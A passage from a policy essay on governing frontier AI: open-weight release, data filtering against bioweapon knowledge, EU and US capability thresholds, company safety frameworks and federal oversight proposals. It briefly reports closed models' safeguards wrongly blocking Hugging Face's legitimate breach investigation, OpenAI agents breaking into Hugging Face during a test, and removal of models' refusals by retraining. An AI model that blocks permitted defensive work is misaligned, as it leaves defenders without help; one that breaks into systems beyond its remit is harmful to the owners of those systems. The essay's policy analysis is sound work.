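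This resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but lasts only two weeks. Z.ai announced a fixed delay but no test result that would have led it to keep the weights private. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Two weeks is enough to fix some of the flaws that the partners find, but most of the maintainers and users who depend on those fixes need longer.

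The Chinese government supports open models but has begun to express concern. According to The Wire China, President Xi Jinping urged developers in July 2026 to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but in the same speech he warned about the pace of AI. The article suggests that limits on openness may now be necessary.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. People can quickly retrain a model not to refuse, but teaching it a subject takes more text and computing power.

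In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version used a blocklist of terms to filter out documents related to biological threats, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent from the final stage. Milder versions added a classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged.

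The filtered models knew little about biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times what models protected only after training could withstand. That is only about 0.05 per cent of the original training text, so an attacker with more text about these threats might get further.

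A more basic limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. That matters for a model like gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to browse the web. The experiments also used small models, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering seems even less promising against hacking, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to write and repair ordinary software.

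OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut in biology text. After the team removed both models' refusals, the models did about equally well on biology tests.

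The two results are compatible because halving the data on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove dangerous documents altogether. Wallace and colleagues suggest that their result may also mean attackers can't gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology data. They did not test that, and they list restoring the filtered documents as one way an attacker might get more out of the model.

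### What open weights are good for

A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to an AI company. Users can adapt the model to their work, and the developer can't change or withdraw a version they rely on. AISI lists these advantages and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to a model's weights.

Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 serious ones, and it offers to scan open-source projects.

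More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter that July asking policymakers not to ban open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. CBS News reports that Amodei replied within days, disputing the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

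The Hugging Face case partly supports Delangue. The company employs engineers skilled enough to set up an open model during an emergency, and it needed one because closed developers had no quick way to recognise a legitimate defender. Vetted-access programmes, such as OpenAI's Daybreak, could meet some of that need without giving attackers the same tool, but defenders would then depend on a company's approval.

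### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should concentrate on preparing for dangerous abilities to spread, rather than rely on efforts to keep them in a few trusted hands. The time available to prepare, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", runs from the first demonstration of an ability until it becomes widely accessible. She considers using this time well "more realistic and less authoritarian" than trying to prevent the spread. She also discusses the buffer in *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

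A comparison with nuclear weapons supports her doubts about control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas a model's weights are a file that people can copy. Training a leading model does require scarce chips, but falling costs are gradually making that less of an obstacle.

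Restricting access can still give people time to prepare, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes adaptation as a complement to controlling what models can do, which seems the better description.

Restricting access may also slow down copying. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai built GLM-5.2 partly by distillation, that is, by training it on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports this unproven claim and says that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If it is true, wide release of the American models shortened the buffer.

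In hacking, a buffer of four to seven months is useful but short. Defenders can repair many flaws in that time, as Anthropic's partners did, but publishing a repair can also help attackers. The Firefox browser's source code is public, so anyone can see a repair there before users receive the updated browser. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Maintainers therefore have to deliver repairs sooner after writing them, which may require changing how they release software.

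In biology, the buffer may be too short for defenses that aren't already under way. A government would struggle to pass a law on DNA screening within six months, let alone prepare a vaccine for an unknown virus. It is also unclear when the buffer starts. AISI saw Mythos Preview take over a simulated network in April 2026, but no comparable result has shown that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If officials wait for such a result before they require screening, an open model with the same ability may be released before the rule takes effect.

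## Capability tiers in European and American law

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted their frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them when they choose. The European Union and several American states now require the largest developers to have such a framework. Lawmakers have defined which harms and companies the laws cover, but they mostly let each company decide how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

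The table shows the position at the start of December 2026. It measures training compute in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic.

| Law | Status | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | Duties began on 2 August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents |
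| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed; audits start in 2028 | Developers of the most advanced models | Adds independent audits |

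### The European Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories must always assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
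- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each of the four, the developer must define risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company that used only OpenAI's High and Critical levels for hacking would therefore have had to add a higher one once a model like GPT-6 Astra reached Critical.

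The developer must then explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for later improvements in the model, for abilities its tests missed and for safeguards that work less well than expected. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow for the first two. If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead.

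The Code doesn't specify how much ability is dangerous or what chance of catastrophe is tolerable. The developer sets both figures, much as it would in a voluntary framework, but it must send its framework to the Commission's AI Office, which can find the justification inadequate. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

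### California's SB 53 and the states that followed

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
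- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The oversight condition leaves a gap for misuse. An attacker who chose the targets and stepped in at key decisions, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, could arguably cause a billion dollars of damage without meeting the definition.

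The law sets a stricter baseline than most company frameworks. A developer may disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is not an AI model of the same general kind. So it can't argue that its chatbot adds no risk because a competitor's chatbot provides the same information.

A developer above the revenue threshold must write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, its capability thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its model weights. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Smaller developers of frontier models need no framework, but they must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

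California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's violation of its own framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Holding companies to their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, because a promise to pause at a stated test score would be easy to enforce, while a promise to "consider" pausing would be almost impossible to break.

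New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach closely, and Illinois's law adds audits. Anthropic backed all three state laws, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, D.C., says none of them requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risk. If that is right, an auditor in Illinois may be able to catch a company that breaks its safety commitments, but not one whose commitments are too weak.

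California may close this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent bodies that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November he also released recommendations from a group of experts. They recommend that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as at release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has yet to act on these proposals.

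### Compute decides who is covered

These laws use training compute, sometimes combined with revenue, to determine which developers must comply. The developer's own capability tiers then determine which safeguards a particular model needs.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes compute thresholds as a proxy for systemic risk, and notes that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had used 10²⁶ operations for reporting before California did. A proxy of some sort is hard to avoid. If a law covered only models that testers had found dangerous, a developer would have to test a model to learn whether the law required it to test. Compute can be estimated before training starts with a common rule of thumb:

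operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

Suppose a large company trains a model for writing and translation. The model has 200 billion parameters and learns from 100 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations (6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴). That exceeds both the European and Californian thresholds. The model is poor at biology and hacking, and reaches none of the company's capability tiers. The company must still maintain a framework, assess the model, publish its findings and report incidents, but its tiers don't require it to use classifiers or vet users.

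Suppose that a start-up with no revenue takes an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens using 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The start-up uses another tenth of that amount to train the model to exploit software flaws, and the resulting model can break into hospital networks. The total is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold and about 3 per cent of the Californian one, so SB 53 does not apply. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but only if it learned that the model existed.

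A model's total size is a poor guide to whether it crosses the threshold. Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token, according to the company's description in Phillips (2026), *Call Me A Radical*. If Amazon had trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the rule of thumb would give 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold.

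A fixed compute threshold also misses a larger number of dangerous models each year, because reaching any given ability takes less and less compute. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in a plan for federal regulation that it published in June 2026. According to The Decoder, the rules would begin at 10²⁵ operations for developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory that has not yet sold anything, which California's revenue test exempts from most duties.

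The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress in July, uses financial thresholds. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have applied when OpenAI's agents, using an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face during a test, a breach that became public two days before the bill was introduced.

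### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The laws rely heavily on what companies write, so the quality of the frameworks matters. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the 12 that companies had published by 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the three leading developers along with companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Naver.

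The team used 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The team also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best practice among the 12 on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
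|---|---|---|
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could therefore triple the median score without inventing anything. Governance has the most room for improvement, perhaps because companies can copy it from older industries. Setting limits on risk has the least room for improvement. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

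Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and their plans for preventing loss of control were mostly research directions. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a position similar to chief risk officer.

The low scores partly reflect the standard of comparison. Aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from, and the criteria build on a risk management framework that SaferAI researchers had proposed themselves. The team graded what companies had written down, so a thin document would score badly even if the company was careful, and a careless company could score well by copying good clauses. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the study. The grades still matter for a law that enforces the written text, because they suggest that a regulator would often struggle to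 show that a company had broken its framework.

### Separate documents for compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four of the EU's specified risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so European law in effect made the company track that category again.

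Separate documents are practical because the definitions of catastrophe differ. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the threshold in California's law is 51 people or just over $1 billion. A single document would have to use both definitions or apply the lower threshold to everything.

The disadvantage is that a company can keep its most demanding promises in the voluntary document, where a regulator may be unable to enforce them, and put only what the law requires in the other. Readers also have to compare the two to find out which rule applies to a given model. Compliance itself might guarantee little. When METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies to adapt, drawn mainly from the EU Code and SB 53, it stated that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

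ARI makes a broader criticism in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, saying that developers have weakened their commitments over the past year and have allegedly reinterpreted requirements they set for themselves. It concludes that companies should advise on the standards but that "those who might benefit from weak oversight" should not write them.

### Levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal that circulated in Washington in November 2026, would have the American government set the levels. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would agree on one hazard scale for every developer, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would be modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and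 loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish it.

Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models and facilities, much like the staff the Pentagon stations in weapons factories to check the work as it happens. The examiners would deal only with national security and would have no control over a company's business decisions or its models' output on other subjects. Defence contractors that hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil penalties.

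ARI has worked out a similar idea in more detail. The blueprint it published in August calls binding federal standards its "keystone" (ARI 2026). Officials would revise the standards in regular cycles, drawing on the industry's best practice. Government examiners would check compliance at first, and accredited private firms could help once there were enough of them to form a market that could resist capture by the companies they inspect. ARI illustrates the process with an imaginary developer called Unicorn, which gives notice 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. The examiners have already followed the model's development for months. A separate team from a national laboratory then tests it. Each member specialises in one danger and tests for it at every developer, so the team can compare models in a way that no single company can.

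The hazard scale closely resembles Anthropic's original safety levels, which were also modeled on biosafety levels. Anthropic knew its own models well and still could not define ASL-4 in a way it was willing to keep. Six months therefore looks optimistic for agencies starting from scratch, even though they, unlike companies, have classified information about weapons and attackers.

Amodei published his own outline for legislation on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table compares it with the unsigned proposal, using the accounts in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

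| | Unsigned proposal | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | One federal hazard scale with safeguards for each level | Thresholds that a model may pass only if safeguards have kept up |
| Who tests | Resident federal examiners | Government agencies or licensed private testers |
| Access inside companies | Full access to models and facilities | Evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Power to stop a model | None stated | Authorities could block training or release |
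| AI used to build its successors | Not covered separately | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may do this work |
| Liability | New penalties for defence contractors | Existing liability continues even for companies that follow the rules |

Both proposals would place outsiders inside AI companies while models are still being trained, when developers have time to change course. Amodei's is stronger because it includes the power to stop a release. Without that power, an examiner who finds a problem has to rely on publicity or the company's goodwill. The unsigned proposal specifies more clearly who sets the levels.

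His outline also goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with members of Congress by early November. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and that other agencies could not act. Officials could almost never have met this standard for biology. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, which is far less than showing that one is imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed.

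Some lawmakers consider even the newer outline too weak. Common Dreams quotes Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

None of these ideas is federal law. The most developed bill on independent assessment is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It uses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. According to ARI, no state law requires this. The original bill would have barred states from adding their own substantive duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues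 (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is revising it to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the prospects of her version, though President Trump could still veto it.

### The case against fixed public thresholds

A threshold written into law is hard to correct. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, often because a definition turned out to be wrong or a test too easy. A legislature can't work at that speed, so a test score written into a statute would soon either become irrelevant or hold back harmless models. Developers can also stay just below a published threshold, for instance by training with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. If officials publish the test questions too, developers can train on them.

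Much of the science needed to set such thresholds is also missing. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably check leading developers' claims about the safety of their models. A government that fixed its thresholds now would be giving legal force to guesses about biology, on which forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

National security officials have a further reason for secrecy. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop a voluntary process in which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework by August and has kept it confidential. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the secrecy is justified because early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could be strategically valuable. The article also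 doubts that there is much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies need not disclose their test results or even say whether they took part. Developers who haven't seen the framework can't prepare to meet its standard, and the public can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

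In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suggests publishing the thresholds and classifying the tests. American export controls worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length, in bits, above which a product needed a licence, and kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise announce that a model needs review once it can carry out a certain kind of attack unaided, without revealing which practice network they test it on.

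That answers the objections about secrecy and training to the test, and regular revision, as ARI proposes, would help with obsolescence. The comparison with encryption is limited, though, because anyone can count the bits in a key, while OpenAI and its outside testers could reasonably disagree about whether the same model broke into "many" hardened systems. A government that published a definition like that would still need examiners to apply it and a way for companies to appeal.
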